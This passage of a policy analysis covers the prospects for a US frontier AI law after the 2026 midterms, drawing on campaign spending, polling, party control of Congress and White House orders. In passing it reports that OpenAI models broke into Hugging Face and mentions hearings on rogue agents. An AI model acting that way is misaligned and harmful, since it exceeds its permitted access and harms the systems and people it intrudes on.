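That victory also lost the network support. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway said he would give no more. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according to a journalist's report that Mowshowitz relays. An Intercept analysis of federal records, which HR NEWS summarizes, found that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested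 general elections.

Public First gained influential allies. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, will enter the House in January. The group also backed Celeste Maloy, the Republican co-sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. But several other Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A bill will need Republican votes in the Senate, so a few more Republican wins would have helped the group more than extra Democratic ones.

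### What the money is likely to buy

Leading the Future's money is best suited to delaying a frontier bill, because Senate Republicans will still have enough votes to block one. In September the network announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has since reminded advocates that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents can also benefit without defeating a bill, because senators whose votes are needed can insist on preemption or weaker audits before supporting it.

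It has limited influence over the candidates it helped. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida with more than $2 million, publicly supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its biggest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear angering voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money.

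Spending by groups that favor regulation could help pass a law, perhaps a stricter one than Anthropic, their largest donor, proposed. Public First, which Anthropic funds, helped elect Wiener by giving $3 million to a committee supporting him. After the donation, he criticized Anthropic's draft bill for protecting the public too little. But most of the winners these groups backed will sit in the House, where a Democratic majority can already pass a bill without them.

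The developers' lobbying seems most likely to produce a modest law. They have reasons to want one, including legal certainty, public trust and relief from differing state rules. In their proposals, they accept publication, testing and outside evaluation, which the largest laboratories mostly do already. They are more cautious about letting an official stop a release or letting states add new duties, the questions that divide Congress. The clearest sign of a stronger commitment in December would be OpenAI or Anthropic endorsing Trahan's revised bill, which keeps the audits and lets states go further.

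## Public opinion and whether voters act on it

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but almost none mention it when pollsters ask them to name the country's biggest problem. The rarity of that answer suggests low salience, meaning that the issue weighs little in people's votes. A senator can safely ignore a preference if the people who hold it choose candidates for other reasons, and industry money is most useful on such issues.

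### What Americans say they want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence". Sixty-five percent said too little and 8 percent said too much. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said too little. The figure for independents is less certain. It was 72 percent in an early table and 61 percent in a later one, after the center changed how it sorted people into parties.

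The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question between June 16 and July 19. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 percent of respondents, and 58 percent of Republicans, answered "too little." Both changes since the previous survey are small enough to be chance. The survey ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind. In early October, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC, a polling center run with the Associated Press, that AI was developing "too fast" (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

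Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February a larger share of Democrats than Republicans had little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Democrats want regulation more than Republicans do but now trust the government less to carry it out, probably because a Republican administration would be in charge. That may be one reason Democrats in Congress want state rules to survive.

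Voters have given Congress little guidance on preemption. In the spring Annenberg survey, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. Trade groups could cite the 52 percent in favor of a single national rule. But a person can want the federal government to lead and still want California to be free to go further, and the survey included no question about that.

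### How the question changes the answer

The hardest test of salience is an open question, which gives people no list to choose from. Gallup has asked for decades, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July, less than half a percent of people gave an answer that Gallup (2026) classed under the advancement of computers and technology, even though they could name more than one problem. The share who named a problem related to AI is probably a little higher, since Gallup may have counted fear of losing a job to AI under unemployment. An open question in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) gave a similar result in February. Its published categories include Jeffrey Epstein, at 2 percent, but not AI.

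People report much more concern about AI when the pollster mentions it first. In April, Chapman University added questions about AI to its yearly survey of Americans' fears. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process. That was the third most common fear, and AI harming the economy was seventh.

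In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. In the network's November exit poll, more than half said data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, reports both numbers. Opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks. The October question made voters pick one issue, while the November question let them call data centers important without ranking them against anything else.

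In the exit poll, voters had to pick one issue on one question, but AI was not among the choices, so the results don't show how many would have put it first. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, a Romanian news report, lists six answers that add up to 100 percent, led by the economy at 39 percent and the state of democracy at 32 percent.

Lau and colleagues interpret the exit poll as an apparent mandate for Congress to address AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This is a reason to doubt the mandate, because the issue mattered to these voters but evidently did not outweigh their party.

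The table runs from the most open questions to the most specific ones.

| Who asked | Dates and sample | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | July 1–19; US adults | Most important problem, in their own words | Under 0.5% name technology |
| NBC News | October; voters | Most important issue facing the country | 3% say AI data centers |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20; 1,330 adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or enough on AI | 65% say too little |
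| AP-NORC | Published October 8; US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% say yes |
| Chapman University | April 7–21; 1,221 adults | How afraid they are of AI harming politics | 51.9% are afraid or very afraid |
| NBC News exit poll | November 3; voters | How much AI data centers affected their vote | More than half say crucial or major factor |

### What voters were worried about

Lau and colleagues say the exit poll question covered AI and data centers, but Reason and CBS News both say it was about AI data centers. So voters were judging data centers at least as much as the models that run in them. Reason says voters' main concern about data centers is the price of electricity.

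Data centers are unpopular with voters. In late October, *National Pre-election Study* (2026) asked 3,915 likely voters whether new data centers were good or bad for the country, and 52 percent said bad while 26 percent said good. An October poll in NPR's *A new poll shows what voters are thinking 2 weeks out* (2026) found that 58 percent expected them to have a negative impact. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a poll in which 72 percent opposed putting an AI data center in their own community. The samples differ, but the results are consistent with people objecting most to what gets built near them.

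The Annenberg surveys suggest that anger at data centers is partly separate from anger at AI, although CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose the buildings. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer. Opposition to a local data center rose from 49 to 61 percent, a change far too large to be chance. The share who wanted more regulation barely moved, and the share who expected AI to harm the country slipped from 42 to 39 percent. If a growing fear of AI had caused the backlash against data centers, all three numbers should have risen.

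Annenberg also asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over ten years. In the summer survey, 69 percent expected harm to personal privacy, 61 percent to children's safety online and 58 percent to jobs. In the spring, 38 percent expected harm to household utility costs. The 13 areas did not include weapons made with AI's help, models escaping their developers' control, or any other catastrophe that the frontier bills address, so the surveys can't show how much of the demand for regulation is for frontier safety.

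Among the six areas in the summer survey, the party gap in expected harm is smallest on privacy and children's safety, at nine points each. It is 16 points on jobs and 21 on the environment. A bill to protect children from chatbots would start with more agreement among voters than a bill about audits, which few have probably thought about. Gallup found that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

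Congress can respond to voters' concerns about AI without regulating frontier developers. The permitting bill that the House passed on November 30 deals with data centers' electricity costs, and a member who voted for it can tell constituents that she has done something about AI. General distrust of AI could still help a frontier bill, because a vote against safety rules would be easy to criticize in an attack ad. But voters who are angry about their electric bills are unlikely to demand that AI developers report safety incidents.

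Voters mostly opposed data centers when they could vote on them directly. Reason counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November, and the side against data centers won all but two. In contests between candidates, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try a new message. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The poll shows which party voters preferred on data centers, but not how many chose a candidate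 because of them.

### When opinion becomes law

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the research on whether governments follow public opinion and concluded that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases scholars had tested. The effect was larger on issues that got more public attention. Three years later he argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers need polls and pollsters ask mostly about issues that already have the public's attention. The studies therefore leave out the many subjects on which legislators hear almost nothing from voters.

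In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in every state and checked whether each state had adopted them. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Both can be true because a policy may become steadily more likely as support grows and still need far more than 50 percent support to pass. An issue's salience was among the strongest influences on whether policy matched majority opinion.

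*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 poll questions about proposed federal policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with whether each change happened within four years. After accounting for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, the views of people with average incomes had almost no effect on the outcome. Even when about 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

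Critics disputed the claim about the average voter more than the 43 percent figure. Omar Bashir argued that middle-income and affluent people hold such similar views that the statistical method could miss middle-income people's influence. Peter Enns pointed out that this similarity means middle-income people usually get what they want, even if only because the affluent want it too. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined the 185 questions on which the two groups disagreed and found that the affluent won 53 percent of the time.

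The dispute over whose preferences shape policy matters less here than it might, because published polls give little sign that rich and middle-income people disagree about AI. The 43 percent adoption rate for changes backed by about four-fifths of the public is more useful. It is much higher than an ordinary bill's odds of passing, but it is a generous estimate for a frontier AI law. Only about two-thirds of adults say the government has done too little on AI, and that is a general complaint rather than support for a particular bill. Congress was also less divided by party in most of the years Gilens and Page studied.

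An issue doesn't always need high salience with voters for Congress to pass a law on it. Few voters were demanding rules for stablecoins when Congress passed the GENIUS Act in 2025, but the companies wanted them and the opposition was manageable. Salience matters most when an organized group is fighting a bill, because lawmakers then need a reason to disappoint that group. A frontier AI bill that sets a federal floor would probably face organized opposition.

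### Background checks for gun buyers

Since 1994, federal law has required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to run background checks on buyers. For years, polls have found that at least 80 percent of Americans, and sometimes more than 90 percent, favor checks on all sales. Most gun owners favor them too, but Congress has never required them.

The best chance to expand background checks on gun buyers came after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote a compromise that would have extended checks to gun shows and internet sales. In April 2013 it got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate did not vote on either. The gun law that followed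 the Uvalde shooting in 2022 tightened checks on buyers under 21 but still did not require checks for private sales.

The usual explanation is that opponents care more about the issue. Pew found in 2013 that people who prioritized gun rights were several times as likely as supporters of gun control to have donated to a group working on the issue. A senator from a rural state who voted for background checks could expect opponents to remember the vote after most supporters had forgotten it.

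The polls may also overstate support, because people who agree with a proposal in a poll may vote against it after hearing the case for the other side. Nevada and Maine held referendums on gun background checks in 2016, and opponents campaigned against them as a burden on ordinary owners. Nevada's measure passed with just over half the vote, and about 52 percent of Maine voters rejected theirs. Support for AI regulation has had no comparable test, since nobody has yet run a statewide campaign against audits.

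Frontier AI rules face less organized opposition among voters than gun control does. The National Rifle Association has millions of members who own guns and vote, while the opponents of frontier rules are mostly companies and investors. They can pay for advertisements, but no large group of voters would punish a senator for requiring OpenAI to hire an auditor. Supporters also lack a large group of voters who would punish a senator for opposing the rules. Gun control has had organized parents and survivors for decades, but frontier safety has no victims who could lead a similar movement.

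### Signs that AI has become a voting issue

The most direct evidence would be a sustained rise in the share of Americans who name AI when Gallup asks an open question about the country's most important problem. A reasonable test would be 5 percent or more naming it for three months in a row, because a single month could reflect one bad headline. Even this would not guarantee a law. In March 2018, after a shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, 13 percent named guns, and Congress still did not pass universal background checks.

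Congressional staff, who advise the members who vote, may notice a change in voters' concern about AI before Gallup does. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior aides, found that 6 percent put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent chose inflation. A sharp rise in the AI figure in 2027 would suggest that members had started to hear about AI from their constituents.

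A primary defeat would be stronger evidence than any poll that voters act on their views about AI, provided the winner had made the loser's record on AI a main theme. The Utah primary that Doug Fiefia won in June comes closest, but it was a state race with other issues in play, and Alex Bores, who had sponsored a frontier AI law, lost his New York primary the same month. Congressional primaries do not start again until March 2028. If an incumbent lost a nomination over AI that spring, Congress would still have several months to pass a law before it adjourned, in the part of its term when it passes the most legislation.

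Incumbents can also change position to avoid such a defeat, so the absence of defeats would not prove that voters are indifferent. Data centers are an example. Desjardins and Anderson reported in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that candidates were racing to take positions on them by August 2026, although few had campaigned on the subject a year earlier. The equivalent for frontier safety would be Republican senators endorsing binding rules when no new incident had forced them to comment, especially senators who had said that voluntary pledges were enough. The evidence would be stronger if a senator said she had changed her position because of what she had heard from voters.

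## The change of party control in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats from January 3, up from 47, their largest gain in a Senate election since 1958, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

Democrats should end with 260 to 262 House seats. On December 1, Lau and colleagues reported at least 259 seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans. Two days later, a recount in southern Minnesota confirmed another Democratic win, bringing the count to 260 to 173 (CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The Republican incumbent had not conceded, and the state was due to certify the result on December 8 (FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District* (2026)). Louisiana will fill the last two seats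 in runoffs on December 12.

### The votes Democrats still need

The table shows how many Republican votes a bill needs if every member votes and every Democrat supports it.

| Step | Votes required | Republicans needed, Congress elected in 2024 | Republicans needed, Congress elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House passage** | 218 | 3 | 0 |
| **Senate cloture** | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| **Veto override, House** | 290 | 75 | 28 to 30 |
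| **Veto override, Senate** | 67 | 20 | 11 |

If Minnesota's board overturned the recount and Republicans won both runoffs, the House override figure would rise to 31.

The drop from 13 to 4 in the number of Republican votes needed for cloture matters most, because most contested bills fail at cloture. But the remaining Republicans will be harder to persuade on average, because Democrats won the more competitive seats, including that of Susan Collins of Maine, who often voted with Democrats. Senator Hawley, who already sponsors a frontier bill, is an obvious first vote. The other three would have to come from senators who have not sponsored one, and each could ask for something in return.

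Absences also affect the two Senate votes differently. Cloture needs 60 votes however many senators turn up, so if one Democrat is absent, a fifth Republican has to vote for it. An override needs two-thirds of those voting, so a Republican who is reluctant to vote against the president can help by staying away. If 16 Republicans were absent, 56 Democrats could reach two-thirds alone, though that many absences are unlikely.

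It is optimistic to assume that all Democrats would vote together. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split in June between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. This hardly matters in the House, where Democrats could lose at least 42 votes and still pass a bill. In the Senate, a Republican vote would have to replace each Democratic defection.

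### What a majority controls

From January, Democrats will chair every committee and so control hearings and markups. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, which the Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August could not do. Altman declined an invitation to testify in September, but a subpoena would be harder to refuse.

Democratic leaders will set the schedule in both chambers, so they can decline to bring up bills that would preempt state laws without imposing federal duties. Democrats will also run the committees that write the first drafts of the annual defense and spending bills, which will make it easier for them to add provisions or keep them out.

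The change of control leaves the Senate's 60-vote threshold in place unless Democrats abolish it. A simple majority can do that by setting a new precedent, so Democrats could lose five of their 56 senators and still succeed. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer of New York as leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen, who had wanted to change the rules. Schumer said they would discuss at length whether to end or reform the filibuster, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026).

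Abolishing the filibuster would do little to help pass a frontier AI law before 2029. President Trump could still veto a bill that passed with 51 votes, and Democrats would then need 67 Senate votes to override him. The change would help only if Trump would sign a bill that fewer than four Republican senators would support, and there would probably be few such bills.

Schumer also named reconciliation as one way to act without Republicans (Smith and Worcester 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Most safety duties cannot be included in a reconciliation bill, and the president can veto it like any other bill.

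### Who will run the committees

The FRONTIER Act's main obstacle in the House has been the Energy and Commerce Committee, which apparently never held a hearing on it. If Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's top Democrat for more than a decade, becomes chair, his record on preemption will matter. He sponsored the 2022 privacy bill, which would have overridden most state privacy laws, so he has accepted preemption before when the federal duties were strong enough. Trahan also sits on the committee.

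Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is in line to lead the House Science Committee. She told Reuters that Democrats would develop "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In 2024 she opposed S.B. 1047, the strict California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, partly because she thought the science of testing models was not ready to support legal requirements. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, will join her in Congress in January.

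AI will compete for the committee's time with Lofgren's planned oversight of the administration's cuts to science and with her other two legislative priorities, quantum technology and fusion. Asked what the committee might start with, she said everything was on the table, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She thought the politics of AI might make a bill on it trickier than bills on the other two.

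In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chairs. In 2024, when she was chair, the committee approved a bill to write the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law, but the full Senate never voted on it. Maggie Hassan will chair the Homeland Security Committee and plans an early hearing on AI risks. Bernie Sanders, who wants to outlaw AI too powerful to control, is expected to chair the committee on health, education and labor.

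Cruz gave the most encouraging sign from the other party. He led the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, but in November he said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The frontier bills also address that risk. Given his earlier position, he would probably ask for a federal ceiling.

Democratic leaders have promised action without naming a bill. Jeffries, whom House Democrats nominated for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, had said in September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on risks to security, workers and consumers. When Schumer spoke about AI two days after the election, he named protecting consumers from the energy costs of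 data centers as the priority.

Schumer's record is also a reason for caution. He led the Senate in 2023 and 2024, when he formed a bipartisan group on AI and invited technology executives to advise it. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, partly on safeguards, but the Senate never voted on a frontier safety bill. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November.

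### The fight over a select committee

Hickenlooper asked both candidates for leader to create a select committee on AI, a temporary panel that would bring Congress's work on the subject together. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls such a panel Congress's best chance to deal with AI that automates AI research.

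Incoming chairs have been less enthusiastic about a panel. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Sanders did not endorse the idea. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against it. Cruz said it "makes no sense" to take the issue away from existing committees. Schumer has not said where he stands.

House Democrats had the same argument the last time they took Congress from a Republican president's party. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on energy and global warming over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. She gave it no power to write bills. It held hearings for four years, but the climate bill the House passed in 2009 went through Energy and Commerce, after Henry Waxman replaced Dingell as chair. An AI panel without legislative power could train members and publicize incidents, but passage of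 the FRONTIER Act would still depend on the permanent committees.

### Bills that could carry an oversight title

Frontier AI provisions might move through Congress faster as part of another bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to attach them to the bills Congress must pass each year. The table lists the main candidate bills in the next Congress.

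| Bill | When Congress needs it | Who writes it | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA user fees** | September 30, 2027 | House Energy and Commerce; Senate health committee | Same House committee as the FRONTIER Act |
| **Debt limit** | Probably during 2027 | Party leaders and the White House | Presidents need it, but leaders usually limit it to fiscal matters |
| **Government funding** | October 1 each year, often extended | Appropriations committees | A funding bill carried the cyber reporting law in 2022 |
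| **Defense authorization** | Usually December, in 2027 and 2028 | Armed Services committees | Broad subject matter; chip-export limits are a precedent if they survive this year |
| **Federal aviation programs** | September 30, 2028 | House Transportation; Senate Commerce | Same Senate committee that handles AI standards |

Congress could attach a frontier AI title to the FDA user-fee bill. The FDA pays many of its drug reviewers with fees from manufacturers, and Congress must renew the agency's authority to collect them every five years. Congress added substantial drug-safety provisions to the renewals in 2007 and 2012. In 2022, leaders left almost all proposed additions out of the renewal and passed most of them in a year-end spending bill. A frontier AI title would look out of place in a bill about drugs, but the Energy and Commerce Committee would control the House text.

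The 44 Senate Republicans could still block any of these bills over a frontier AI title. Attaching the title helps only if at least four of them would rather accept it than delay the rest of the bill.

### Whether a change of party produces laws

Between 1947 and 1990, Congress enacted important laws at almost the same rate when control was divided between the parties as when one party held both the presidency and Congress. David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, listed 267 such laws in *Divided We Govern* (1991), using journalists' accounts from the time and the later judgments of policy experts. Congress enacted about 12.8 of them per two-year term under one-party control and 11.7 under divided control.

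Sarah Binder, another political scientist, pointed out that Mayhew counted the laws that passed but not the problems that Congress failed to solve. In *Stalemate* (2003), she used New York Times editorials to list the issues Congress faced in each term and calculated the share that ended without a law. By that measure, divided government did increase deadlock, but polarization between the parties and disagreement between the House and Senate increased it at least as much.

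Binder's result suggests that a frontier bill is less likely to fail over disagreements between the House and Senate when one party leads both. Such disagreements stopped the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 and blocked the oil spill bills for 14 years. But polarization makes passage harder, and it is much greater now than in most of the years she studied. The main conflict will also now be with the president.

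*The Limits of Party* (2020), by James Curry and Frances Lee, examines how often a majority party achieves its goals, which is closer to the question Democrats face. It tracks the priorities that majority leaders announced from 1985 onward. The parties failed on about half of them, and holding the presidency as well helped less than one might expect. Disagreement within the majority was a common reason for failure. When a party succeeded, it had usually won substantial support from the minority, and polarization had done little to change this.

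This research is evidence against a plan to pass a frontier bill with Democratic votes alone. A bill with a federal floor could still pass, because a floor can have Republican supporters such as Maloy. But if Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte and nobody replaces him, her bill will resemble the priorities that usually fail.

The last comparable change of control was in January 2007, when Democrats took both chambers while George W. Bush was president. Bills in that Congress met nearly every outcome that a frontier AI bill could.

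After recalls of millions of toys with lead paint, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by votes of 424 to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. President Bush signed it in August 2008, although his administration had objected to parts of it. The act requires independent laboratories to test children's products and lets state attorneys general sue to enforce it. An AI audit law would impose similar requirements, but the dangerous toys were physical products that parents had at home.

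Democrats got the first federal minimum wage increase in ten years by attaching it to a war funding bill in May 2007. President Bush had already said he would accept an increase with tax breaks for small businesses, so the funding bill sped up a deal that was already possible.

Congress also voted to expand a health insurance program for children. Bush vetoed the bill twice. The House's first vote to override him was 273 to 156, 13 votes short of two-thirds. Democrats won the presidency in 2008, and Barack Obama signed an expansion two weeks after taking office.

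### The case that Democrats will legislate

Hickenlooper calls the next two years an "audition" before the 2028 presidential election and names AI safety as one of three subjects on which Democrats must show results. About half of House Democrats signed the September letter asking for votes on AI safeguards (Stan 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Democratic leaders will now set the House schedule, so those members can no longer blame Speaker Johnson if no vote takes place.

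The bills are also further along than most of a new majority's proposals. Sponsors wrote and revised three of them in the past six months, and Trahan's office says she will pursue another to clarify companies' liability when AI systems cause harm. Republicans who want a law have a reason to join early, because the text will be harder to change after a markup.

Mills thinks that a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition, and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He advises investors on politics and has no obvious reason to favor a law. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, but also because they were worried about the returns on AI spending.

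### The case that they will investigate and wait

The new majority has other priorities. Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration, with early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits (The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026)). Representative Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, wants the party to spend three-quarters of its time on affordability. Time the Senate spends on a bill that Trump has threatened to veto would leave less for these priorities.

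Investigations need no Republican votes. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the many that lawmakers have promised. Many of these concern chip sales to China, government surveillance and Google's dealings with schools, which have little to do with frontier safety. Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers did not intend. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* predicts that hearings and investigations will continue even if major bills stall or Trump vetoes them.

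Waiting also hurts Democrats less than it hurts the industry. State laws stay in force while Congress does nothing, and no ban on them can pass without Democratic votes. A Democratic president in 2029 might sign a stronger law than Trump would. Some Democrats will remember the precedent of the children's health insurance program, whose expansion Bush vetoed in 2007 and Obama signed in 2009.

The strategy is risky, though. Democrats might lose the 2028 election, and even if they win, they will probably still need Republican votes for cloture unless they abolish the filibuster. The health program already existed, so its supporters lost only an expansion while they waited, but delaying a frontier law until 2029 would leave the country without federal incident reports or audits for two more years of AI development. Members who take catastrophic risk seriously can't easily defend that delay, whatever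 its electoral advantage.

Democrats don't have to choose one course at the start. The hearings on rogue agents and company disclosures could supply evidence for a bill, much as the 2007 toy recalls did. House Democrats could also pass a strict bill that they expect to fail in the Senate and then campaign on it, which would have the same effect as waiting.

Republican sponsorship will be the best early clue to whether Democrats are trying to pass a law or preparing for the 2028 elections. If Cantwell and Cruz introduce a bill on catastrophic risk together in the first half of 2027, Democrats are trying to pass a law. They are probably preparing for the elections if the House passes a bill that has no Republican sponsor in the Senate.

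## The president's signature and the substitutes for a statute

President Trump can veto any frontier AI bill that Congress passes before January 20, 2029, and Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override him. The day before the election, he told a *New York Post* podcast that if his party lost Congress, "I guess I'll become Mr. Veto." But in the same answer he said he expected Democrats to send him bills for "a month or two", get tired of vetoes, and then "make a deal" (Sanders 2026, *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms*). He had been blunter on October 23, when he told reporters, "I veto everything" (El Cronista, *Veto, veto, veto*).

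If the podcast answer is the better guide, a frontier bill would do worse in early 2027 than later in the year, once both sides were trading concessions. The White House has already put in writing what it wants from Congress on AI.

### What the White House has asked for

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the order Trump signed on December 11, 2025, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard — not 50 discordant State ones". Until Congress passed one, federal agencies would try to hold back state regulation. Besides the lawsuits and the broadband money, the order told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. The order came closest to a federal duty on developers when it told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for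 AI models that would override state rules.

Agencies carried out only part of the order. In May 2026 National Law Review reported that the Justice Department had set up its task force but that the Commerce Department had not finished its list of "onerous" state laws. The communications commission's deadline depended on when that list was published, so its work had stalled too. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had called the order "entirely unenforceable", according to Lau and colleagues. Colorado's decision to replace its law suggests that he exaggerated, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand.

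The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, is the best guide to what Trump might sign. It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", bar states from regulating AI development, and stop them from penalizing developers for crimes others commit with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

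The framework offers very little federal regulation in exchange. Congress would create no new rulemaking body and would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. The framework's only passage on frontier models calls for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand them and plan for the risks, partly by consulting the developers. The framework would not require safety plans, audits or incident reports, and it would give no agency the power to stop a model. For frontier developers, it would work much like the moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

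The White House's letter against the Utah bill in February is harder to interpret. The bill had the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act and fairly light duties, yet the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. It may have objected to any state regulating AI development, which would fit the framework it published a month later. Or it may have objected to published safety plans and incident reports themselves, in which case it would also oppose a federal bill with the same duties. The first reading became more likely over the next few months, as the administration grew much more willing to have the federal government examine models.

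### The review that became voluntary

According to NOTUS, officials changed their tone on AI safety after Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose ability to find software weaknesses alarmed the intelligence agencies. In early May the administration was considering a rule that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs.

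Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 that was already milder than this. A draft that Politico obtained would have given the government 90 days to review a model, on a voluntary basis. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that he did not want to risk the United States' lead over China, according to Newsday. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

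The president signed a different version on June 2 without a ceremony. PPC Land reports that it cut the review period to 30 days, and The Washington Times (2026) notes that it bars any reading of the order as a licensing or clearance requirement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order omitted both preemption and the national disclosure standard that the December order had raised.

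In about a month, the plan shrank from compulsory clearance to a voluntary 30-day window. Trump accepted that the government should see powerful models before the public does, but a few calls from the industry apparently persuaded him to drop a stronger text on the day he was due to sign it. A frontier bill would face the same lobbying during the ten days the president has to act on it.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

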